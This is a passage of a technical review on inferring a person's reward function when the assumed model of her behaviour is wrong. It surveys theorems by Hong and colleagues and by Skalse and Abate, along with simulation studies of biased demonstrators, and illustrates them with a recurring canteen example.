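The case of unlimited data shows most easily why curvature gives a limit. The learner's task is then like finding the top of a hill, where the height at each point is the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the person's choices if that point is her reward function. The true reward function can't be further below the top than the KL divergence $D$, because no point on the hill can be higher than a perfect description of her behaviour would be. If the hill falls away at least as fast as the parabola, the true reward function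 is therefore at most $\sqrt{2D/c}$ away from the top.

### The limit for a preselected drink

In the example of the canteen app that always preselects coffee, the true value of coffee minus that of tea is −0.5, but the assistant infers about 2.2, so the squared error is about 7.3. Under the assumed model, Nadia would take coffee 38% of the time, but she takes it 90% of the time, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.60.

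For a Boltzmann choice between two options with $\beta = 1$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of either option. At a value difference of 2.2, $p$ is 0.9, so $c$ can be at most 0.09. The limit on the squared error is then at least $2 \times 0.60 / 0.09$, or about 13.3, nearly twice the actual squared error. That is fairly tight for a general theorem, but it allows the inferred difference to be anywhere from about −4.1 to 3.1, so we can't tell from it which drink Nadia prefers.

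The limit is looser if the assistant considers a wider range of values. If it considers differences of up to 5, $c$ can be at most about 0.0066, and the limit rises to about 180. If the range is unrestricted, $c$ is zero and there is no limit. Hong and colleagues also apply the condition to the person's real behaviour. If preselection adds 2.7 to the value of coffee, Nadia's real choices would vary little with her tastes near a difference of 2.2, which would lower $c$ to about 0.007 and raise the limit to about 160. But with unlimited data, the hill argument uses only the curvature of the assumed model, so the limit of 13.3 still holds.

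The theorem gives a much tighter limit for small biases. Suppose the assistant only considers differences between −1 and 1, so that $c$ is about 0.197. The assistant is then guaranteed to get the sign right as long as the squared error stays below 0.25, which means a KL divergence below about 0.025. This guarantee holds until preselection has raised Nadia's share of coffee from 38% to between 48% and 49%, close to the 50% at which the sign actually flips.

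### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues apply the theorem to two well-known biases. In both, the person follows the Boltzmann formula but miscalculates the value of each action.

The first is a false belief about how the world responds to actions. People tend to overestimate their control over chance events, for instance, and the paper models this by raising each outcome's true probability to a power $n$ and rescaling. Take the one flight in five that a strike cancels. With $n = 2$, Nadia would put the chance of a strike at about 6%, and as $n$ grows she becomes certain that no strike will happen. If $\Delta_P$ is the largest total difference between believed and true probabilities for any action, the KL divergence between the person and the model is at most

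$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward for one step and $\gamma$ the discount rate.

For a short-sighted person, who discounts at $\gamma^*$ while the model assumes $\tilde\gamma$, the corresponding limit is

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

These formulas show that the error shrinks to zero as the bias does, but they're too loose to be reassuring about a bias of a given size. Suppose there are four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount rate of 0.98. If a move goes astray 30% of the time and the person believes the figure is 29%, the formula's upper limit on the KL divergence is 400. If she discounts at 0.97 instead of 0.98, the limit is about 133. A divergence of 0.60 was enough to reverse Nadia's taste in drinks. The real divergences are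 probably far below these limits, but the formulas can't prove that.

### Measuring error by how the reward ranks plans

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by the squared distance between the learned and true rewards. Suppose soup is worth 2 to Nadia, salad 1 and a sandwich 0. An assistant that learns 20, 10 and 0 has made a large numerical error, but it will always order the right lunch. Suppose she also values tea at only 0.01 more than coffee. An assistant that learns the reverse will always order the wrong drink, even though its error is small.

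They use a different measure, the STARC distance, which compares how two reward functions rank policies. To compute it:

1. Take all the reward functions that differ from the given one only by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, neither of which changes the ranking of policies, and pick the one with the smallest numbers (formally, the shortest when we treat it as a vector).
2. Divide it by its length, so that only the relative sizes of the rewards matter.
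3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the distance between the two results.

The answer is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If Nadia picks one of three dishes each day, step 1 subtracts the average value of the dishes from each dish's value. The table compares the two measures for several things the assistant might learn.

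| Learned values of soup, salad and sandwich (true values 2, 1, 0) | What the assistant orders | Squared distance | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 10, 0 | Soup | 405 | 0 |
| 2, 1.5, 0 | Soup | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 1, 2, 0 | Salad | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 0 | Anything | 5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2 | Sandwich | 8 | 1 |

A small STARC distance between the learned and true reward functions limits the regret from optimising the learned one, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. If the distance is large, there is a pair of policies for which following the learned ranking would cause high regret. Skalse and colleagues proved in earlier work that any other measure with both properties is equivalent to STARC distance, up to constant factors.

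Several of Skalse and Abate's theorems concern errors of 0.5 or more. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as roughly the distance between two unrelated reward functions, but their formula gives about 0.71 for functions at right angles to each other. An error of 0.5 is still serious. In the table, the assistant makes an error of this size when it confuses Nadia's favourite dish with her second favourite, and she loses half of what is at stake.

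### Which departures each model tolerates

With a distance in hand, Skalse and Abate define what it means for a behavioural model to survive being wrong. As before, $f$ is the model the learner assumes and $g$ is the person's real one. The model $f$ is *ε-robust to misspecification with* $g$ if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever the learner finds a reward function that explains the person's behaviour under $f$, it is within a distance ε of her true reward function.
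2. Any two reward functions that produce the same behaviour under $f$ are within ε of each other.
3. Every behaviour that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can also produce.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

Condition 1 matters most. Condition 2 excludes models that succeed by luck, such as one that cannot tell two very different reward functions apart and does well only because this particular person never shows the behaviour it predicts for both. Condition 3 ensures that the learner never encounters behaviour that its model rules out, and condition 4 just ensures that the model is wrong in some way.

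Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already worked out which errors in the three most common human models still let the learner get the answer exactly right. The first model assumes that the person never errs, and the second that the person is Boltzmann-rational. The third, *maximum causal entropy*, assumes that the person tries to collect reward while keeping their behaviour as random as possible, with a weight that sets how much the randomness counts.

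Maximum causal entropy and Boltzmann rationality can predict different choices when an action affects which options come later. Suppose canteen A serves one dish worth 1 to Nadia, and canteen B serves three dishes worth 0.9 each. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational Nadia goes to A slightly more often, 52% of the time, because it has the best dish. With a weight of 1 on randomness, a maximum-causal-entropy Nadia goes to B 73% of the time, because it gives her more to choose from. An assistant that watched this second Nadia but assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the best dish at B was worth about 1 more than the dish at A.

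| Assumed model | Departures that still leave the best policy correct | Departures that still leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| The person never errs | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour that includes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

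The middle row gives the most encouraging result in this line of work. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will find the best policy even for a person who doesn't follow the formula at all, as long as the action she takes most often in each situation is the best one for her. Nadia doesn't meet this condition when the app preselects coffee, because she wants tea but usually takes coffee.

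Getting the best policy right is enough if the assistant can carry it out. If it can't, perhaps because the soup has run out, it needs the rest of the ranking, and the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to get that right only if nothing but $\beta$ is wrong. The 2024 paper relaxes this requirement by allowing errors of up to ε in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model is ε-robust to exactly those people who behave as a Boltzmann-rational person would with a reward function within ε of their real one. The corresponding result holds for the maximum-causal-entropy model. A model that assumes the person never errs is not ε-robust to any departure once ε is small enough, except in the trivial case of a single situation with two actions.

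### A discount rate that is off by 0.01

To apply any of these models to decisions that unfold over time, the learner has to assume how strongly the person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate showed in 2023 that if the assumed rate is wrong at all, the learner can't be sure of finding the best policy. Their 2024 paper proves that, in any environment where actions make a difference, even the smallest error in the rate means the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds for any model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping, which includes all three in the table. The result contradicts their 2023 supposition that an almost correct rate would give almost correct results.

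Suppose Nadia can go straight home, which is worth nothing to her, or stop at the canteen first and get a lunch worth 5 one step later. Her discount rate is 0.99, so stopping is worth $0.99 \times 5 = 4.95$. The assistant assumes a rate of 0.98 and looks for reward functions under which stopping is worth 4.95. Two of the many that fit are:

- 0 for entering the canteen and 5.05 for lunch, since $0.98 \times 5.05 \approx 4.95$
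- 980 for entering the canteen and −994.95 for lunch, since $980 - 0.98 \times 994.95 \approx 4.95$

Nadia's behaviour is consistent with both reward functions. But at her real rate of 0.99, stopping is worth about 5 under the first and about −5 under the second, so the second implies that she would rather go home hungry.

An assistant with the second reward function would still send Nadia to lunch if it kept planning with a discount rate of 0.98, because its two mistakes cancel. It would go wrong if somebody corrected the discount rate, or if it used the reward function in a new situation where the mistakes no longer cancelled. The main reason to learn a reward function is to use it in new situations.

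### Slightly wrong odds on the soup of the day

Skalse and Abate prove a matching theorem about the environment's transition probabilities, which determine where each action leads. If the learner is even slightly wrong about them for a single action in a single situation, the usual models are not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

Suppose soup is worth 4 to Nadia on average. She knows that the soup of the day is tomato 60% of the time and leek 40% of the time, but the assistant thinks the odds are even. Any two values that average 4 fit what it sees. For example, both soups could be worth 4, or one could be worth 104 and the other −96. At the real odds, the average value of a bowl is 4 if both soups are worth 4, 24 if tomato is worth 104, and −16 if leek is. If the assistant later learns the right odds, its estimate of how much Nadia likes soup will depend entirely on which pair of values it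 happened to choose.

Skalse and Abate also give an example with a slippery grid. Someone who tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three movements. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give leftward movements the opposite values, nobody can tell them apart on the slippery grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

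In these examples the learner is wrong about the world and the person is right. The same mathematics applies when only the person is wrong, as when people overestimate their control over events. The learner then misjudges the person's beliefs and will tend to read her mistakes as things she wants.

### People who barely care

In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also prove a theorem about small errors of any kind in the person's behaviour, such as those from observing her only a limited number of times. If a behavioural model is continuous, meaning that small changes in the reward function produce small changes in behaviour, then no limit on the error in behaviour, however strict, guarantees a STARC distance below 1. The Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models are both continuous.

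This happens because people who barely care about something behave in nearly the same way, even when their preferences are opposite. If $\beta$ is 1 and Nadia values tea 0.01 more than coffee, she takes tea 50.25% of the time. If she values it 0.01 less, she takes it 49.75% of the time.

This seems less worrying than the theorems on discounting and transition probabilities, since an assistant that gives Nadia the wrong drink when she barely cares does her very little harm. Skalse and Abate agree that the example isn't too concerning by itself, but they point out that the obvious repair, allowing only reward functions of some fixed size, fails. That size can come almost entirely from parts that never affect a choice, such as a pleasure in arriving at the canteen that is always cancelled by a displeasure on leaving. The part that does affect Nadia's choices can still be as small as we like.

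A better repair would set a minimum and a maximum size for the part of the reward function that affects choices. Among Boltzmann-rational people whose preferences stay within those limits, behaviour that is similar enough must come from similar reward functions, so small errors in behaviour would again produce small errors in the ranking. A designer would need some reason to think the overseer's preferences were strong enough to meet the minimum.

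### What the two groups disagree about

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' theorem uses the wrong distance, assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, and relies on a condition, strong log-concavity, that nobody has examined properly.

The strongest criticism is of the distance. People learn reward functions to choose between plans, and a small squared error doesn't guarantee that the learner will choose well unless the person's preferences are large compared with the error. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that other measures may be more robust. They reply that the learner may use the reward function in an environment nobody has specified yet, and that any disagreement between two reward functions, however small, matters a great deal in some environment. They therefore measure the error in the reward function's numbers rather than the performance of the resulting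 policy.

STARC has this problem too, because its regret guarantee holds only for the discount rate and transition probabilities used to compute it. Skalse and Abate concluded in 2023 that the standard models can't guarantee the right answer in every new environment, even when the model of the person is correct.

The assumption of a single best reward function fails when the learner can consider every possible reward function, because potential shaping always produces others that fit just as well. The assumption also isn't independent of log-concavity. If two reward functions led to exactly the same behaviour, strong log-concavity would require every action to be more probable under the reward function halfway between them, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. So wherever the positive theorem applies, no two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

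Hong and colleagues describe the assumption as rather strong and treat ambiguity as a separate question. The assumption is reasonable if the learner has only a few things to find out, such as how much Nadia prefers tea to coffee. But the theorem does not apply to a reward function represented by a neural network, because many settings of the network's weights represent the same function.

The paper doesn't establish when people's behaviour can be expected to be log-concave, and it warns that anyone who relies on the limit when the condition fails could make catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it. Read literally, the condition is also stricter than the chocolate example suggests, because it has to hold in every situation. If one parameter is Nadia's taste for soup and another is her taste for tea, her choice of drink doesn't vary with the soup parameter, so the condition fails.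 This problem looks repairable, because with unlimited data the hill argument only needs the curvature to hold on average over the situations she meets. The counterexample on the grid is harder to repair, and similar cases could easily arise when a person plans several steps ahead.

Hong and colleagues could object in turn that Skalse and Abate consider only the worst case. A single pair of reward functions is enough to stop a model from being ε-robust, even if the learner would almost never choose the bad one. In the lunch example, a mistake of 0.01 in the discount rate changed the value of stopping by about 10, and this reversed a preference worth 5 only because the rewards were large, about 1,000. If the designer knew that no reward in that example was larger than 10, the same mistake could change the value of stopping by only about 0.1.

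In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of reward functions can remove the bad pairs. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount rate does no harm. They add that a guarantee for a restricted set holds with high probability if the true reward function probably belongs to that set and the learner considers only functions in it.

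The dispute therefore comes down to what the designer already knows about the overseer's reward function. If that function depends on only a few unknown numbers of moderate size, a better model of her behaviour should give a better estimate of what she wants, as Hong and colleagues claim. Without these restrictions, Skalse and Abate's theorems show that no such guarantee is possible. The restrictions help only if her true reward function satisfies them, and the designer cannot check that with either group's mathematics.

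### An overseer who acts on a slightly different reward

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid some of the ambiguity by letting the learner watch the same person in several environments with different transition probabilities. In the soup example, suppose the kitchen makes tomato half the time in one month and 80% of the time in the next. If Nadia's choices show that soup is worth 4 to her on average in the first month and 5.2 in the second, then tomato must be worth 6 and leek 2. Earlier work showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Villin and colleagues add a method for choosing the environments that reveal the most.

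Their main results assume that the person follows the maximum-causal-entropy model exactly. An appendix relaxes this, assuming instead that her behaviour in every environment is what the model predicts for some reward function close to her real one. This would describe someone who is slightly mistaken about her goal, or who is more or less random than the learner assumes. Skalse and Abate's theorem allows the same kind of departure.

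Villin and colleagues prove that the learner's loss, compared with the best policy under the true reward, is then at most a constant multiple of the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second is the largest loss the person herself incurs by acting on the slightly wrong reward function, and it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. The learned reward function is therefore about as good a guide as her own behaviour, and more data can't make it better than that.

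If the overseer differs from the model only in how random she is, the permanent term grows at most with the square of the mismatch, so its upper bound is four times as large for a 20% mismatch as for a 10% one. Skalse and Abate found that this kind of mismatch does no harm, but they consider only whether the learned reward function ranks policies correctly. Villin and colleagues include randomness in a policy's value, so a learner that gets the amount of randomness wrong loses some value even when its ranking is right.

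The guarantee covers only small departures, and the allowed difference shrinks as tasks get longer. If the features that make up the reward have size at most 1 and the model's equivalent of $\beta$ is also 1, the two reward functions must be within 0.5 of each other for a single decision, about 0.009 for a ten-step task, and about 0.0001 for a hundred-step task. Differences that never affect the person's behaviour in the available environments don't count. Preselecting coffee shifts Nadia's apparent preference by 2.7 in a single decision, which is well outside the limit.

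She would break the assumption even with a small shift if the app preselected coffee on some days and tea on others. Her choices on each day would fit a reward function that slightly overvalues the preselected drink, but the theorem requires a single reward function to explain her choices on all days.

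## Experiments with simulated people whose biases are known

The theorems give worst cases and upper limits, so they don't show how wrong a learner usually is when, for instance, it doesn't know that its overseer is short-sighted. Measuring that requires comparing the learned reward function with the true one, which nobody knows for a real person. Asking her isn't enough, because inferring her reward function from her own reports requires an assumption about how those reports relate to what she wants, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality*. If the assumption is wrong, a learner that infers her reward function correctly will be scored as wrong.

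Researchers therefore write a program to simulate the person. They give it a reward function and a bias, record what it does, and run the learner on that data. They can also give it one bias at a time, which nobody can do with a real person.

### Small biases in a maze and a moon landing

Hong and colleagues used simulated people to check their theorem that the error in the reward shrinks with the error in the human model. In one set of tests, the person moves through an 8-by-4 grid that contains a goal worth 3, a waypoint worth 1, and lava. Moves go astray 30% of the time, and the person gets stuck on reaching the lava or the waypoint. The learner knows everything except the value of the goal, which it picks from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. It assumes the person is noisy but otherwise rational.

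Some of the simulated people underestimate how often moves go astray, so they head for the goal past the lava when the waypoint would be wiser. Others discount the future too heavily and settle for the waypoint. A learner that doesn't know about these biases will probably overestimate how much the first group values the goal and underestimate how much the second group does.

In all three of Hong and colleagues' grids, the error in the goal's value rose with the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model, but less than proportionally. The same false belief about stray moves caused a larger error in one grid than in the others, but it also changed the person's behaviour more there. The divergence therefore predicted the error better than the size of the bias did.

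The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly sideways thrust moves the craft, and others had not finished training.

In each of these tests, the learner had to find only one number. Skalse and Abate's objection concerns learners that can consider a very wide range of reward functions, so these results don't answer it.

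### A short-sighted driver reveals more

Chan and colleagues asked how much a learner can find out if it knows the person's bias exactly. They started from the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a situation from the next reward and the value of the situation that follows. Changing one part of the equation produces one kind of bias. For example, exaggerating the probability of good outcomes makes the simulated person an optimist, and looking only a few steps ahead makes them short-sighted. Chan and colleagues built eight kinds of bias this way, each with an adjustable strength, and compared the biased people with a perfectly rational one.

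The learner's score is its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function, so lower is better. The first test used 20 randomly generated worlds with ten situations and two actions each, and 64 candidate reward functions. A learner that has seen nothing gives each candidate a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of about 4.2.

For seven of the eight biases, the learner did better at some strength of the bias than it did with the rational person. The exception was a bias that shrinks large gains and losses and can weight losses more heavily. When the learner had 30 steps of behaviour to work with, it learned most from a strong optimist. These results are for the best setting of each bias, and many other settings made learning harder.

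A simulated driving task shows where the extra information comes from. A driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The learner considers four weights that the driver might put on maintaining speed, and it knows how many steps ahead the driver plans.

- A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight is. The learner's log loss was 1.383, and guessing among four candidates gives 1.386, so it learned almost nothing.
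- A driver who plans three steps ahead merges if the weight is low, but overtakes the front car by going off the road if it is high. The learner's log loss was 0.690, as if it had narrowed four candidates down to two.
- A driver who plans five steps ahead also does one or the other, and the log loss was 0.824. This is what one would expect if only one of the four weights were high enough to make the driver overtake.

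Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. In this driving task, that would mean teaching them to drive off the road.

### Worse than not learning

The learner did much worse when it didn't know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues had it assume that everyone was Boltzmann-rational, it would sometimes have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its prior.

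The canteen app that always preselects coffee shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that Nadia prefers tea by 0.5, which is true, or coffee by 0.5. If it learns nothing, its log loss is 0.69. If it instead assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ and sees her take coffee at 90 of 100 lunches, it gives the truth a probability of about $e^{-40}$, for a log loss of 40.

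Chan and colleagues give the example of a grid with two rewards. A person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to the bottom reward because the top one is too far away for them to consider. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

An approximately right model was often enough to avoid the worst of this. In many cases, a learner that was given the kind of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that modeled a person who ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps as one who discounts steeply, or the reverse. This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a tiny mistake about the discount rate can ruin the result. The likely reason is that Chan and colleagues' learner chose among 64 reward functions of moderate size, which probably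 didn't include the extreme ones that the theorem relies on.

### Learning the bias from data

If the designer doesn't know the bias, the learner may be able to infer it. To test this, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. After training, the learner can infer the reward function behind a new policy by searching for one that makes the network return that policy.

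Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that a learner can't infer both how a person plans and what they value from behavior alone, so Shah and colleagues added assumptions. Both of their methods assumed that the person plans the same way in similar tasks. One method learned how the person plans from 7,000 tasks in which it was told the person's reward function. The other had no known rewards, so it assumed that the person is close to optimal. It first trained a neural network to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together.

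Each task was a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. There were six simulated people: one without a bias, two hyperbolic discounters (one naïve and one sophisticated), one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. Each also had a version that made random errors following the Boltzmann formula. The table gives the reward an optimal planner collected by pursuing the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over each group of people.

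| How the learner models the person | No random errors | Random errors | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan optimally | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained to plan with Boltzmann errors | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network that learns the bias from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network that starts near optimal and learns the bias | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, near optimal | 96 | 48 | 72 |

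When all the methods used a network, learning the bias did better on average than either fixed assumption. But Shah and colleagues concluded that this gain was much smaller than the loss from using a network at all. For the simulated person with no bias and no random errors, the exact planner reached 98%, while the networks that learned the bias reached 86% to 89%.

That conclusion fits the people who made no random errors. For those who did make them, the exact planner often failed completely, reaching only 9% with a person who had no other bias. Shah and colleagues tested only one exact planner, so it is unclear how well one designed for noisier people would have done.

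Systematic biases also reduced performance surprisingly little in this task. The exact planner lost at most two percentage points under each bias except short-sightedness, where it lost about eleven. Shah and colleagues suspect the effect was small because the learner only has to find the best square, and a biased person who eventually gets there still reveals where it is.

The second method depended on the assumption that the person is close to optimal. Without that starting point, the learner collected about 3% of the maximum reward, yet it was the best at predicting what people would do. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72% of the unbiased person's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. The exact planner predicted only 26%, although it had found nearly all the reward. All these scores are lowered because several moves are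 often equally good, but choosing the learner with the best predictions would still have meant choosing one that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

The first method has a different problem outside a simulation. It requires a real person's reward functions for thousands of tasks, which experimenters don't have.

### Options the person never considered

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In their example, a shop sells two packs of peanuts, and the shopper notices only the one with flashy packaging, which costs more and contains less. A robot that thinks she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

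Freedman and colleagues sorted these mistakes into five classes. Suppose Nadia likes soup best, then salad, then a sandwich. The table gives an example of each class and the average regret they measured for that class in their experiments. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options, so a negative number means the mistake helped.

| Nadia considers | The assistant thinks she considers | She takes | What the assistant infers | Average regret for this class |
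|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Soup, salad | Soup | Soup beats salad | 0.04 |
| Soup, salad | All three | Soup | Soup beats both | −0.04 |
| Soup, salad | Soup, sandwich | Soup | Soup beats the sandwich | −0.001 |
| Salad, sandwich | All three | Salad | Salad beats both | 0.228 |
| Salad, sandwich | Soup, salad | Salad | Salad beats soup | 2.059 |

In the first three rows, Nadia considers her favourite dish, so everything the assistant infers is true, even when she never made the comparison. In the fourth row, the assistant is wrong about soup but right about the sandwich. In the last row, the dish she took is the worst of those the assistant thinks she considered, so its only conclusion is the opposite of the truth.

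The experiments used four grids of 20 by 20 squares with lava and a goal worth 2, and the robot had to infer how much the person minded lava and each extra step. The median regret was zero in every class, because the mistake usually wasn't large enough to change what the robot did. The high average in the last row came from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

The first two rows cancel exactly, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would choose the same thing from either set, swapping the real options and the assumed ones turns one kind of mistake into the other and reverses its effect. The expected regret is therefore zero if both mistakes are equally likely, but a designer has no particular reason to think they are.

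Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume that the person considered too many options than too few. This makes the outcome in the last row less likely, but it doesn't always help. The peanut shopper noticed only one pack, the robot assumed she had noticed two, and it still learned the reverse of what she wanted. The protection in the fourth row applies only if the person compared at least two options.

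They also tried a bias that a real person might have. The simulated person considers only routes that finish at the goal, since "goal" sounds like the place to stop. The robot also considers a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal, so it treats the person's walk through lava as a deliberate rejection of the safe route. The robot's regret was 0.67. If the person had chosen something that the robot thought impossible, the robot would have had a sign that its model was wrong.

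### An overseer who is trying to teach

A person who knows that a machine is learning from her may choose actions to teach it her preferences. Suppose Nadia likes soup slightly better than salad and would normally choose soup on 73% of days, but chooses it every day while the assistant is learning, to make her preference clear. If the assistant assumes she is choosing as she normally would, it will overestimate how much she prefers soup. If it assumes she is teaching when she isn't, it will underestimate her preference.

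Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which assumption is safer. They treat the person and the robot as players in a game in which both receive the same payoff, and prove that taking the person literally is more robust to being wrong. The reasoning is easy to follow if each party responds as well as possible to a simpler version of the other:

1. A literal learner does as well as any learner can with a person who isn't teaching. A learner that wrongly expects teaching can therefore only do as well or worse with her.
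2. A teacher picks the behaviour that works best with a literal learner. She could always have chosen not to teach, so her teaching can't lower their shared payoff.

A literal learner therefore does at least as well with a teacher as without one, but a learner that wrongly expects teaching has no such guarantee. Milli and Dragan report that experiments with human data support the theorem. The second step assumes that the teacher knows how the learner will interpret her. If Nadia makes her point by taking soup every day, she doesn't know how a literal learner will interpret her, and her teaching can mislead it.

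### Four kinds of feedback at once

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether other kinds of feedback can make up for a wrong model of how people give one kind. Its learner combines comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops (in which the person interrupts the robot). It uses a separate behavioural model for each kind of feedback, with one reward function shared by all four.

They then made the simulated person behave differently from the model. For example, the demonstrator followed the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 0.1$, while the learner assumed $\beta = 10$. If one move is worth 1 more than another, the learner expects the demonstrator to make the better move 22,000 times as often as the worse one, but the demonstrator makes it only 1.1 times as often. The comparisons were also much more random than the learner assumed, the ratings contained extra noise, and the person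 was less inclined to stop the robot than the learner assumed.

The table gives the results, averaged over ten runs, in a small grid with a cliff. A score of 100 means a near-optimal policy, and 0 means acting at random. With all four kinds of feedback and the right models, the learner scored 100.

| Kind of feedback with the wrong model | That kind alone, right model | That kind alone, wrong model | All four kinds, one wrong model |
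|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 59 | 47 | 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 | 15 | 38 |
| Ratings | 41 | 30 | 100 |
| Stops | 84 | 29 | 100 |

When all four models were wrong, the learner scored 43 in one grid and 50 in another. The score of 50 was the same as when only the model of demonstrations was wrong.

The learner had 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops, but only one demonstration, and misjudging the demonstration did by far the most damage. This is probably because random comparisons contradict each other and largely cancel out, while a single demonstration has nothing to contradict it. Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong $\beta$ does not harm the ranking, but their theorem assumes the learner has unlimited behaviour to learn from.

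In these tests the person was mostly just noisier than the model assumed. A systematic bias could be more damaging, because it could skew several kinds of feedback in the same direction. If Nadia always overlooks the soup counter, her ratings of the canteen and her choices will both make soup look less attractive than it is. Baur and colleagues say they have not yet tried their method on real feedback, which may be biased in this way.

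### Real players with an assigned goal

The simulated people have only the biases the experimenter gave them. Chan and colleagues note that real people have a mixture of biases, some of them undiscovered. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their sets of options at random, which they concede isn't realistic. The simulated worlds are also tiny, and the true reward function is normally among the learner's candidates. These experiments can therefore measure the harm from a wrong behavioural model, but not the harm from a set of candidates that leaves out the person's real values.

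Hong and colleagues got closer to real behaviour by having ten people play Lunar Lander. The game sets the position of the landing pad, so the experimenters knew where the players were trying to land. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off to one side. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true model of a person. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed this program with a near-optimal pilot, increasing the program's share step by step.

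The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the model came closer to the imitation, and no small mismatch produced a large error. The test's contribution is the steady decline, since the last model in the series was the imitation itself and was bound to have a small error. But the imitation blends ten people into one, and a designer who doesn't already have a copy of the person can't improve a model by mixing in more of that copy. The method also works only for goals that an experimenter can assign and that the players adopt.

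## How well Boltzmann rationality describes real human choices

Most of the simulated people in these experiments followed the Boltzmann formula or something close to it, so the results provide little evidence about how well the formula describes real people. Studies of real choices show that people mostly pick the better option when one is clearly better, as the formula predicts. But the formula makes systematic errors when options resemble each other, when people have habits, and when the outcome of a choice is uncertain.

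### From choice experiments to robots

The psychologist Duncan Luce published the rule behind the formula in 1959. His choice axiom implies that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. Suppose Nadia takes soup 60% of the time, salad 30% and a sandwich 10%. If the sandwiches run out, under the axiom she would still take soup twice as often as salad, so the figures become 67% and 33%.

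The formula follows from the axiom in a few steps:

1. Choose any option as a reference and give it a score of 1. Here it is the sandwich.
2. Score every other option by how many times as often she takes it as the reference. Soup scores 6 and salad scores 3.
3. Since the ratios are the same on every menu, the probability of an option on any menu is its score divided by the sum of the scores on that menu.
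4. Every positive number is the exponential of some other number, so write each score as $\exp(\beta\, r(o))$. With $\beta = 1$, soup is worth about 1.8 more than a sandwich and salad about 1.1 more.

Step 4 says nothing new about behaviour. Reward inference adds the claim that $r$ measures what she wants.

In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden made the formula a standard tool for forecasting how people travel. Economists call his version the logit model, which treats the value of each option as a weighted sum of features such as cost and travel time. Forecasters estimate the weights from trips people have made.

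According to Hong and colleagues, a popular version in reward inference is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. In this version, a person chooses among whole sequences of actions, called trajectories, and picks each with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Roboticists usually call this Boltzmann rationality too, though it corresponds to what Skalse and Abate call maximum causal entropy.

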